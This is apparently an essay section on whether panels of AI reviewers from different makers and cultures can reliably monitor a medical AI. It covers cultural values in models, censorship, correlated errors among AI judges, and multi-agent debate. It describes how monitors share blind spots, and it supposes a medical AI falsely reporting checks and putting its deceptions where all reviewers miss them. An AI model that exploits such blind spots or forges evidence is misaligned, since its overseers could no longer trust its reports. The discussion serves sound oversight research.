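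Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request resemble each other partly because they share a subject and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% were still more than 80% similar. Pairs in the original study were that similar two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. Nobody knows how much of the rest is specific to AI, because Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers to the same requests.

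Neither paper measured moral judgments. Two AIs could write the same advertisement and still disagree about euthanasia. But the similarity suggests that the developer's nationality makes less difference than one might expect. Researchers have also tested the effect of nationality directly.

### Do Chinese models have Chinese values?

Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, says that French and American values "differ in subtle but important ways", and he worries that American models will shape how other countries see the world. Gardels quotes him in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* to support the idea that different civilisations will build AIs with different values. There is less evidence for this idea than its popularity suggests. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models, including Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.1, with people in several countries.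 All eight, including the French model, were closer to people in the United States than to people in France.

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, the largest direct comparison of Chinese and American models, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models from each country two surveys. One had 19 World Values Survey questions about which actions can be justified, and the other had 36 items about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. They then compared the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. On both surveys, all 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, this tendency was only about a tenth weaker in the Chinese models.

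Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex harder to justify than Americans did, and corporal punishment easier to justify. The models leaned towards the American answers, and the Chinese models were on average slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese moved its answers a little towards those of the Chinese respondents. Haslett and colleagues can only guess why the models lean American, because developers keep their training data secret. Possible reasons are that about half the text on the web is in English, that Chinese companies may have trained models on the outputs of American ones, and that the common practice of training models to be harmless may favour a liberal idea of harm.

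Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from an online debating site, and found that each pair resembled its own country's people on six dimensions of culture, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. For example, the American models tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned, and the Chinese models tended to disagree. But the comparison used only the statements on which the two pairs gave different answers, which makes the pairs look further apart than they are. Both studies could be right if Chinese and American models agree on most questions and differ on the rest in the direction one would expect from their countries.

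Models differ more clearly when the subject is political. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models from the United States, Europe, China, Russia, Israel and Arab countries to describe 3,991 political figures. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourably its own description portrayed the person. Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with equality, human rights and minority groups, while models from Arab countries were relatively unfavourable to them. The language of the question also mattered. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, stood out from the rest when asked in French or Spanish, so developers can apparently make a model different on purpose.

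Buyl and colleagues didn't compare the models with the public in each country, so their results show that the models differ, but not that any of them represents a culture. They also found that American models differed from one another over progressive values, and that Chinese models made mainly for domestic users differed from those made for international users. Such differences within a country may come from the companies that develop the models. *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites a finding by Bladon and Bent that much of a model's geopolitical bias arises in post-training, which the developer controls.

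### A culture and its government

Laws can also make models from different countries differ. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and providers of many public services must pass a security assessment before releasing them. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American models less than 3% of the time. One Chinese model wrongly described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

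The rules explain the refusals better than Chinese culture does, though the study is observational and can't prove that the rules caused them. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap on 30 less sensitive topics, where culture would be expected to produce a similar one. Switching from Chinese to English also made less difference than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one, which suggests that Chinese-language training text was not the main reason. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals was a version from before the rules took effect.

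This matters most to the panel of reviewers when a complaint is about a government. Suppose a health ministry hides an outbreak and the medical AI repeats the official figures. People in that country might condemn this as strongly as people anywhere, even if a national model that had learned to avoid embarrassing the state did not object. The panel would then mistake a legal difference for a cultural one, and would treat the deception as a contested case instead of an agreed fault.

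Using a foreign model doesn't fully avoid the problem. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found text from Chinese state-coordinated media in about 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents in a widely used training collection, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. After they gave the American model Llama 2 extra training on 6,400 state-scripted news articles, its answers about China's government and leaders were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. They also studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. Where the state had more control over the media, commercial models described the government more favourably in that country's language.

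A designer who fine-tunes a reviewer on a country's newspapers to make it more authentic may therefore give it the government's opinions. Surveys are a safer source, but people who live under censorship may be careful what they tell an interviewer, and may have formed their opinions without facts the state withheld.

### People whom the most common answer leaves out

Even an accurate survey of a free country would find more than one set of values. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) points out that the World Values Survey represents a country's mainstream views, not all of its views. A Nigerian AI reviewer that always gave the most common Nigerian answer could ignore the Igbo or the Yoruba on any question where they were outnumbered, and a New Zealand reviewer could ignore the Māori in the same way. Minorities in China face a further obstacle because the state censors views about ethnic minorities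 that differ from its own.

The most common answers may not describe a typical person. If 60% of a population give the most common answer to each of ten unrelated questions, only about 0.6% would give it to all ten. Real opinions are correlated, so the true share would be higher, but an AI that gave the most common answer to all 223 questions could still represent a combination of views that hardly anyone holds. Five such AIs could match the human diversity score exactly and still leave out most of the disagreement within the five countries.

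### The answer depends on how one asks

All these comparisons assume that a model has values a test can find. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, gave GPT-4o 72 questions with two possible answers and told it to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. Depending on the format, the model gave only the number of its choice, explained its reasoning first, or wrote something longer, such as an editorial or a reply to a radio host. The researchers then compared its answers with those of people in each country, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match.

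| Country | Number only | Reasoning first | Longer writing | Longer writing with no clear position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

For China, having the model reason before it answered raised the score by 0.08, more than the difference between China and the United States in any one format. However, the margins of error overlap, and this is a single model. The last column may matter more, because it shows that GPT-4o often took no clear side when it could write freely. A test that requires a number, as Xu and colleagues' did every time, may therefore record an opinion that the model would not otherwise express.

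Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible choices and varied the topic and the role each model played. For some models they also varied the language and the amount of randomness in the answers. These changes could shift a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. A test like this can therefore show that one model is more traditional than another. It is less reliable for measuring how close a model is to Nigerians, because rewording the test changes the model's score but not the human figure.

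Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what an AI will do. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which the values a model expressed in a questionnaire were almost unrelated to those in its free writing (a median correlation of 0.04), and another in which stated values were only weakly related to behaviour in a donation task. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) suggests one reason might be that a model recognises a values test and gives the answer that seems expected. It instead studies the advice that models give about careers, families and health.

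Some anthropologists would object to measuring values this way. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that values emerge from social life and that numbers taken out of context can miss them. She uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a wink, which is physically the same as a twitch but means something different. A family's silence at a bedside could likewise be a deception or a courtesy that the patient understands, and a score for "honesty" would not show which. Measurement can still be useful, but this objection is a reason to test the reviewers on the decisions they will have to make. Researchers could give all five the same clinic records, ask patients, relatives and nurses in each country to judge the same cases, and see whether the AIs disagree where the people do.

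## Do AIs from different makers make different mistakes?

Five reviewers can disagree about how to treat a dying patient and still miss the same false report. With the unchecked prescriptions, the log might show a completed check for each batch but a blank result for half the prescriptions in it. Reviewers that read only the batch line would all pass the report. Mutual monitoring requires reviewers that make mistakes on different cases, and several researchers have measured how much the mistakes of AIs from different companies overlap.

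### Nine models and a hundred people

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used nine models from seven developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek) as judges. For two of the three datasets, each judge read a pair of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "The patient is thirsty" neither follows from nor contradicts "A nurse hands a patient a cup". For the third dataset, the judges chose the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had labelled each one, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

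These tests measure reading and inference, not the ability to catch misconduct, and Kohli did not choose the judges for cultural differences. But a reviewer needs the same reading and inference skills to compare the medical AI's messages with its logs.

### How many votes nine judges are worth

A judge's error on an item counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The correlation between two judges' errors, φ, is 0 if knowing that one judge is wrong doesn't help predict whether the other is, and 1 if they always go wrong on the same items. Correlated errors are mistakes that coincide more often than they would by chance.

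Suppose that each of k judges has errors with the same variance v, which measures how much they vary from item to item, and that every pair has the same correlation φ. The variance of the judges' average error is then

[kv + k(k − 1)φv] / k² = (v/k)(1 + (k − 1)φ),

because there are k judges and k(k − 1) ordered pairs of judges. For n independent judges, the variance would be v/n. The effective number of votes is the n that makes the two equal:

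n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The statistician Leslie Kish used this kind of correction for surveys in which some respondents resemble one another. Kohli found an average φ of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. As the number of judges grows, this figure approaches 1/φ, which is 2.56 here. Adding any number of similar judges would therefore add less than half a vote.

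| Correlation of errors (φ) | 5 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The effective number measures independence, not skill. Nine independent judges that were usually wrong would still be worth nine votes.

A larger panel did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three datasets and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. Another panel of 32 models judged whether 1,000 online comments were toxic, the task in these tests that is closest to spotting bad conduct, and got 1.68 effective votes. On the three original datasets, other measures, which take account of which wrong answer a judge gives and how divided people were, put the panel's worth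 at between 2.3 and 6.5 human judges, or at most about a fifth of its size.

Kohli found that rewording the question, reversing the order of the answers or making the models' output more random hardly helped. The nine judges were still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. When the judges wrote out their reasoning first, the figure fell to 1.94, perhaps because they reason in similar ways. Kohli didn't try giving the judges different identities, so the effect of five cultural prompts remains unknown.

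Models from different countries sometimes made more similar mistakes than models from the same country. The errors of Mistral Large 3, a French model, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese one, had a correlation of 0.56, while those of two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. The lowest correlation for any pair was 0.16, between two American models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout.

### The cost in accuracy

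To measure how much the correlation weakened the panel, Kohli simulated one in which each judge kept its own error rate but made errors independently of the others. The simulation accounted for each item's difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about it.

| | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Explanations (AlphaNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
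| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Majority if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Effective votes, nine AI judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

The panel scored 8 to 22 points lower than a panel of independent judges would have, and on two of the datasets its best member alone did better than the whole panel. Unanimous answers were also less reliable than they seem. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

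All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these were hardly mistakes, since 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had given the judges' answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

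Better ways of counting the votes recovered little of the loss, and no weighting can reveal a mistake that all nine judges make. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges, and also a method that estimates each judge's typical errors from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap, even though the accuracy weights used the correct answers, which a real panel would not have. Giving less weight to judges whose errors were correlated closed 21% of the gap on a separate test of chatbot replies but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI.

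People appear to be about twice as independent as the AIs, but the comparison overstates their independence. Kohli estimated the human figure by drawing ten labels for each item from the pool of 100, so the estimate misses habits that two particular people shared. The same people's majority also defined the correct answer, so any mistake most of them made was counted as correct.

### A blind spot that all the monitors have

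The effective number of votes is an average, but how well a monitoring system works can depend on the worst cases. In the earlier example, each monitor caught 70% of faults, and one alarm was enough to block an action. Suppose each monitor still catches 70% of faults overall, but all of them miss the same 5% of faults, and their misses among the other 95% are independent.

| Number of monitors | Faults missed if all misses are independent | Faults missed with a 5% common blind spot |
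|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% |

The miss rate never falls below 5%, however many monitors the designers add. With five monitors, it is 21 times what it would be if their misses were independent. Yet the correlation between any two monitors' misses is only 0.12, so by Kish's formula the five are worth 3.4 independent votes, which looks adequate. A hospital would therefore need to know what share of faults all the reviewers miss, as well as how correlated their errors are on average. The 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong are a similar measure, but for sentences instead of faults.

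Correlation has one advantage under the one-alarm rule. If all five monitors raised their false alarms on the same actions, they would block only 10% of innocent actions, compared with 41% for independent monitors.

A blind spot could do much more harm if an AI wanted to deceive the panel. It might contain 5% of honest mistakes, but an AI that had found it could put every deception there.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

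Kohli's panel was small, but larger comparisons found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another collection of 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice.

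Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A hospital that buys AI reviewers from two companies may still get almost the same reviewer twice. For example, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the times that both were wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

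Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 employers ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers' rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the models' agreement may not all be error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected would have had a much lower chance of an interview elsewhere than if the rankings were unrelated.

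Similarity also affects how an AI judges the one it is watching. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the answers of 39 others to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. They measured how similar two models are by

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often the two give the same answer and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The measure also counts how much confidence each model has in every possible answer.

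The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate judges resemble accurate models, which deserve higher marks. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also found a preference linked to model family in all four families it tested.

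The clinics' reviewers therefore need to differ from the medical AI as well as from one another. Even five reviewers would all approve the medical AI's dangerous advice if they shared its false belief about a drug interaction.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. They warn that people may come to rely on AIs to oversee other AIs just as their mistakes are becoming more alike. The finding is a correlation, and they offer only a preliminary analysis of its cause.

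### How a panel can still beat a single judge

Panels of AI judges became popular partly because of an earlier, more encouraging result. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, with a panel of three smaller models from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI. The judges decided whether a chatbot's answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. On one set of questions, the panel's agreement with human markers was 0.763 and GPT-4's was 0.627, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much to run.

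Verga and colleagues compared their panel with GPT-4, which was a weak judge on this task. Telling it not to "overthink" the question raised its score to 0.725. Claude 3 Haiku, the panel's best member, scored 0.749 alone, almost as much as the panel, and beat the panel on another set of questions by 0.873 to 0.867. Kohli found a similar pattern on MNLI, where the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, well above its members' average of 67.5% but level with its best member.

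A panel worth only about two votes can still be useful, because its users may not know which member is best. In Kohli's test, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on one set of sentence pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the other, and Kohli needed the correct answers to find that out. Sometimes a panel also does better than its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), this was true of 21 configurations of AI judges that checked labels for online shopping data, though together they were worth only about 2.6 votes.

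The *SynthAVE* figures also give a rough idea of how many independent votes five cultural prompts on one model would be worth. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At those rates, five reviewers from one family would be worth 1.6 votes and five from different families 2.1, so using different makers would add only about half a vote.

Choosing panel members for their differences may help more. Li and colleagues scored every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 models, and found that a panel of the most accurate judges was never the best. By replacing at most two members, they raised one measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed ranked among the top six for accuracy, and those they added ranked fifteenth or lower. The gains in accuracy are small, but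 they show that a weaker reviewer with unusual strengths can improve a panel more than another strong one. To choose reviewers this way, a hospital would need cases with known answers. It could plant false reports in copies of old records and see which ones each reviewer missed.

### What happens in mixed juries of people

Research on human juries offers some support for mixing backgrounds. *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) describes a study of 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan, made up mostly of residents called for real jury duty. Fifteen juries had four White and two Black members, and fourteen were all White. All the juries watched a 30-minute summary of the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault, then had up to an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

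| Average per jury | Mixed | All White |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 51 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Facts of the case discussed, of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.4 | About 2.5 |

The mixed juries discussed more and were more accurate. Sommers found that most of the difference came from the White jurors, rather than from Black jurors contributing facts that White jurors had overlooked. White jurors in mixed juries each raised 5.3 new facts on average, compared with 4.3 in all-White juries, and made fewer errors. Even before anyone had spoken, 34% of White jurors in mixed groups thought the defendant guilty, compared with 51% in all-White groups. Sommers suggests that sitting with Black jurors made White jurors more anxious to avoid prejudice, and so more careful, though he did not test this directly.

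An AI reviewer might not benefit from being on a mixed panel. If it gives its verdict without knowing who else is on the panel, the other reviewers can't make it more careful. If it does know, researchers would have to test whether knowing changes how thoroughly it reads the evidence. The jury study is also limited. Only one jury convicted, so Sommers could not compare verdicts, and the juries in Michigan were mixed by race rather than by national culture.

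### AI jurors

Since 2025, researchers have also put AIs on mock juries. The University of North Carolina's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025) describes one at its law school, where ChatGPT, Claude and Grok heard a robbery case based on a real one. The defendant was a Black teenager who had stood near the victim while someone else demanded money. At first, ChatGPT leaned towards conviction, Claude leaned towards acquittal and Grok was undecided. After discussing the case, all three voted to acquit.

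The judge in the real case had convicted, and an appeals court had upheld the conviction. The AIs may have corrected a human error or made one together, and we can't tell which from a single trial. Eisha Jain, a law professor on the panel that discussed the trial, raised another possible shared blind spot. According to UNC School of Law, she doubted that AI jurors would ever ask why the matter was a criminal case at all.

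*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the jury from the film *12 Angry Men* by having one model play all twelve jurors, each with a different character. The trial was run 18 times, nine with GPT-4o and nine with Llama 4 Scout, and 17 runs ended without a unanimous verdict. The characters spoke and voted differently, but in every run they cited the same few facts from the case file. The experiment was small, with three runs for each set of conditions, but it illustrates how characters played by one model can disagree on the verdict while reading the evidence in similar ways.

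Assigned identities can also introduce errors. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play 12 American jurors with different backgrounds and politics in 500 invented criminal cases, making 432,000 decisions in total. The jurors were generally more lenient towards defendants with backgrounds like their own and harsher towards those with opposite backgrounds. Their assigned politics also affected the severity of their verdicts. The jurors did not deliberate and the cases had no correct verdicts, so the results don't show whether identities make mistakes less correlated. But they suggest that a culture-grounded reviewer might judge an AI partly by whose culture it represents.

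### Giving monitors different evidence

All these panels gave every judge the same text. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) points out that designers of AI monitors rarely give them different sources of evidence, although monitors that read the same document can all be fooled by it. In the clinics, one reviewer could check the medical AI's report against the log, another could check it against the pharmacy's stock, and a third could ask a sample of patients what they had received. A forged log would then deceive only the reviewer that relied on it.

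Cultural grounding could be useful here because it could give a reviewer evidence that the others lacked, even if they all had the same values. For example, a reviewer might be able to talk to patients in Hausa or Yoruba and understand what they were too polite to say.

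## Does debate among AIs correct errors or let the majority win?

A reviewer that learns something from patients in Hausa helps the panel only if the other four take it into account. The designers could let the reviewers discuss each case before voting, so that one that has found a false report can show the others where to look. But discussion also lets each reviewer see when it is in the minority. Researchers have mostly studied such discussion through multi-agent debate, in which several AIs answer a question separately, read one another's answers and usually the reasons for them, and then answer again, for one or more rounds.

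### Debating etiquette in 75 countries

In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging result on culture. They used roughly 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Each model read a story, the name of the country and a rule of etiquette there, and decided whether the characters followed the rule, broke it or did neither. The rule might be that guests take off their shoes at the door, and the story might describe a guest who keeps hers on.

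Seven small models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, made 21 possible pairs. A debate had four steps:

1. Each model answered without seeing the other's answer.
2. Each wrote a comment on the other's answer.
3. Both read the answers and comments, then answered again.
4. If they now agreed, their answer stood. If not, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, read the whole exchange and decided.

The final answers were right 76.3% of the time on average, compared with about 67% for the same models working alone. In 20 of the 21 pairs, debate was more accurate than either model alone. Part of this gain came from the exchange of comments, which raised the share of stories that both models got right from 29.5% to 63.7% before any judging.

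Debate also narrowed the gaps between cultures slightly. Ki and colleagues divided the accuracy for each group of countries by the accuracy for English-speaking countries, so 1 means equal accuracy. For single models, stating the rule in the prompt raised the average across groups from 0.905 to 0.960. Debate added less, raising it to 0.972.

The judge, Gemma 2 27B, scored 79.2% working alone, and only two of the 21 pairs did better with its help, so anyone who had the judge could usually have skipped the debate. The stories had right answers because the prompt stated the rule, and no model represented a culture. The test is relevant to whether a reviewer can work out what a family in Lagos expects, but not to whether the norms of Lagos or Auckland should govern a policy that both have to follow.

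### Looking for common ground

In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave each of five agents a culture. The agents were an urban planner in Amsterdam, a computer science student from Guangzhou, a public health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each had a short biography and a list of values, such as filial piety or hospitality.

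The agents first answered a question from their own points of view. They then read one another's answers and revised their own, with instructions to look for what the answers shared, turn cultural details into general principles and keep their own insights. The paper calls this "Seeking Common Ground while Reserving Differences". A final model merged the five answers into one.

Tan and colleagues wrote 100 questions about food, festivals, manners and daily life, in English and in Chinese. A panel of AI judges, which also had cultural identities, voted on whether each answer favoured a particular culture. The table shows the percentage of answers that the panel found unbiased.

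| Model and language | Direct answer | Ordinary debate | Cultural debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 69 | 59 | 86 |
| Mistral Large, English | 62 | 40 | 91 |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 81 | 63 | 94 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 77 | 47 | 83 |
| Mistral Large, Chinese | 60 | 34 | 69 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 73 | 58 | 75 |

Ordinary debate, without the cultural identities or the instruction, did worse than no debate in every row. In a separate test with a single judge, the full method scored 80%, compared with 59% without the identities and 61% without the instruction. Adding a third round cut the score from 80% to 64%, perhaps because the agents had lost useful cultural detail by then.

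The scores depend heavily on which model judges the answers. GLM4 passed more than 90% of the answers from every method, while Llama 70B passed between 6% and 53%. Tan and colleagues also ran each test only once.

An answer about what to cook for guests can include several cultures by mentioning hotpot, mansaf and ugali. The clinics can't resolve their dispute this way, because they have to tell either the patient or the family first. Five reviewers with the same instruction might agree that doctors should break bad news with compassion, but that wouldn't settle whom to tell first.

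### Does talking add anything to voting?

Most debates end in a vote, and voting alone can improve on a single answer. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave five copies of a small model seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. To separate the effect of debate from that of voting, they compared a vote on the copies' first answers with a vote after debate.

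| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote after the best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate improved the copies' results on some of the seven tests but worsened them on average. Longer debates were usually worse. When every Qwen agent could see all the others' answers, accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

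Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how an agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent has A points of belief, of which a are on the right answer, so it gives the right answer with probability p = a/A. It then sees m answers and adds one point to an option each time that option appears. If those who gave the answers are right with the same average probability p, the agent expects mp of the answers to be right. Its expected probability of being right after the update is

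(a + mp) / (A + m) = (Ap + mp) / (A + m) = p.

For example, if an agent has 6 of its 10 points on the right answer, then on average three of five answers will be right, which would give it 9 points out of 15, or 60% again. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Any one debate may make the agents more or less accurate, but on average their accuracy stays the same. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual agents barely changed from round to round.

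Debate can make the final vote less accurate by making the agents' answers less independent. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. If debate brings all five to the same answer and each is still right 60% of the time, their majority is also right only 60% of the time.

The model assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. If right answers are easier to defend than wrong ones, debate should help, and Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found large gains on puzzles of this kind. The agents had to work out which characters always told the truth, which always lied and which might do either. Teams of three agents discussed one character at a time. Their vote solved 17% of four-character puzzles before debate and 69% after it. For eight-character puzzles, the figures were 3% and 36%.

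An agent can check another agent's argument about such a puzzle step by step. Most of these teams also mixed different models, whereas the main tests by Choi and colleagues used copies of the same model. But discussing each character in turn made the agents go over the puzzle again, which might have improved their answers even without hearing from the others.

To test whether debate itself helps, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with reconsidering alone. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 difficult exam questions. When they disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasons (full debate). The majority was right on 76.2% of all the questions at first, and on 77.35% both after reconsidering alone and after full debate, which used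 57% more text.

### Persuaded or outnumbered?

The same experiment can distinguish agents that switched because they were outnumbered from agents that switched because an argument persuaded them. The table covers 5,200 cases. Each case is one agent's answer to a question on which the five agents disagreed. The second row counts only agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone but switched to another agent's answer after seeing it. The third row counts only those that did not switch until they had read the reasons.

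| What made the agent change | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasons as well | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

More than a third of the agents changed their answers without any influence from others, so counting every change after a debate as conformity would greatly exaggerate it. Of the agents that had kept their answers when alone, 29% switched after seeing the others' answers. Slightly more of these switches corrected a mistake than introduced one. Reasons were no better at correcting errors than the number of agents behind an answer, since they led more agents to abandon right answers than to adopt them.

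A wrong answer can be more persuasive when it comes with a plausible argument. Hao and colleagues picked cases in which agents had seemed easy to mislead and had one other agent give a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer 64% of the time when it came without an argument, and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible but false one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 20% and 37%.

Hao and colleagues also showed agents four answers and varied how many were right. Accuracy was 5.6% when none was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. One right answer against three wrong ones helped little. Adding a second right answer made the largest difference, partly because the wrong answers no longer had a majority.

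Wu and colleagues measured how often agents in a majority changed their answers. When an agent and one of its two teammates agreed on a wrong answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the right one 34% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one team, did so only 3.6% of the time. When the shared answer was right, every model kept it more than 97% of the time. The third agent was not necessarily right when the other two were wrong, so the figures don't directly measure how often a correct dissenter persuades the others. But they suggest that its chances depend a great deal on which models it has to convince.

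### Giving in without changing one's mind

An agent that joins the majority may still be working from its original premises. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tested this with facts that take two steps to work out. For example, to complete a sentence about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the building to Spain and then to Madrid. After the model answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again, all without any mention of Spain.

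Llama 3.1 8B gave in 90% of the time, Qwen3.6-27B 39%, Gemma 4 E4B 25% and Qwen3.5-4B 8%. Ni and Zou then examined each model's internal activity as it began its second answer. They ranked the words the model was closest to producing and measured how often the intermediate step, Spain in this example, was in the top 100. They subtracted the rate for an unrelated place, so a score of 0 means no trace of the original premise. Among agents that had given in, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 for Llama.

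A model might compute "Spain" just because it has read the question, so Ni and Zou don't claim that these agents secretly believed their first answers. But in the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the original premise brought 41% and 19% of agents back to their first answer, compared with 8% and 9% when the researchers strengthened an unrelated place. Strengthening the premise had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

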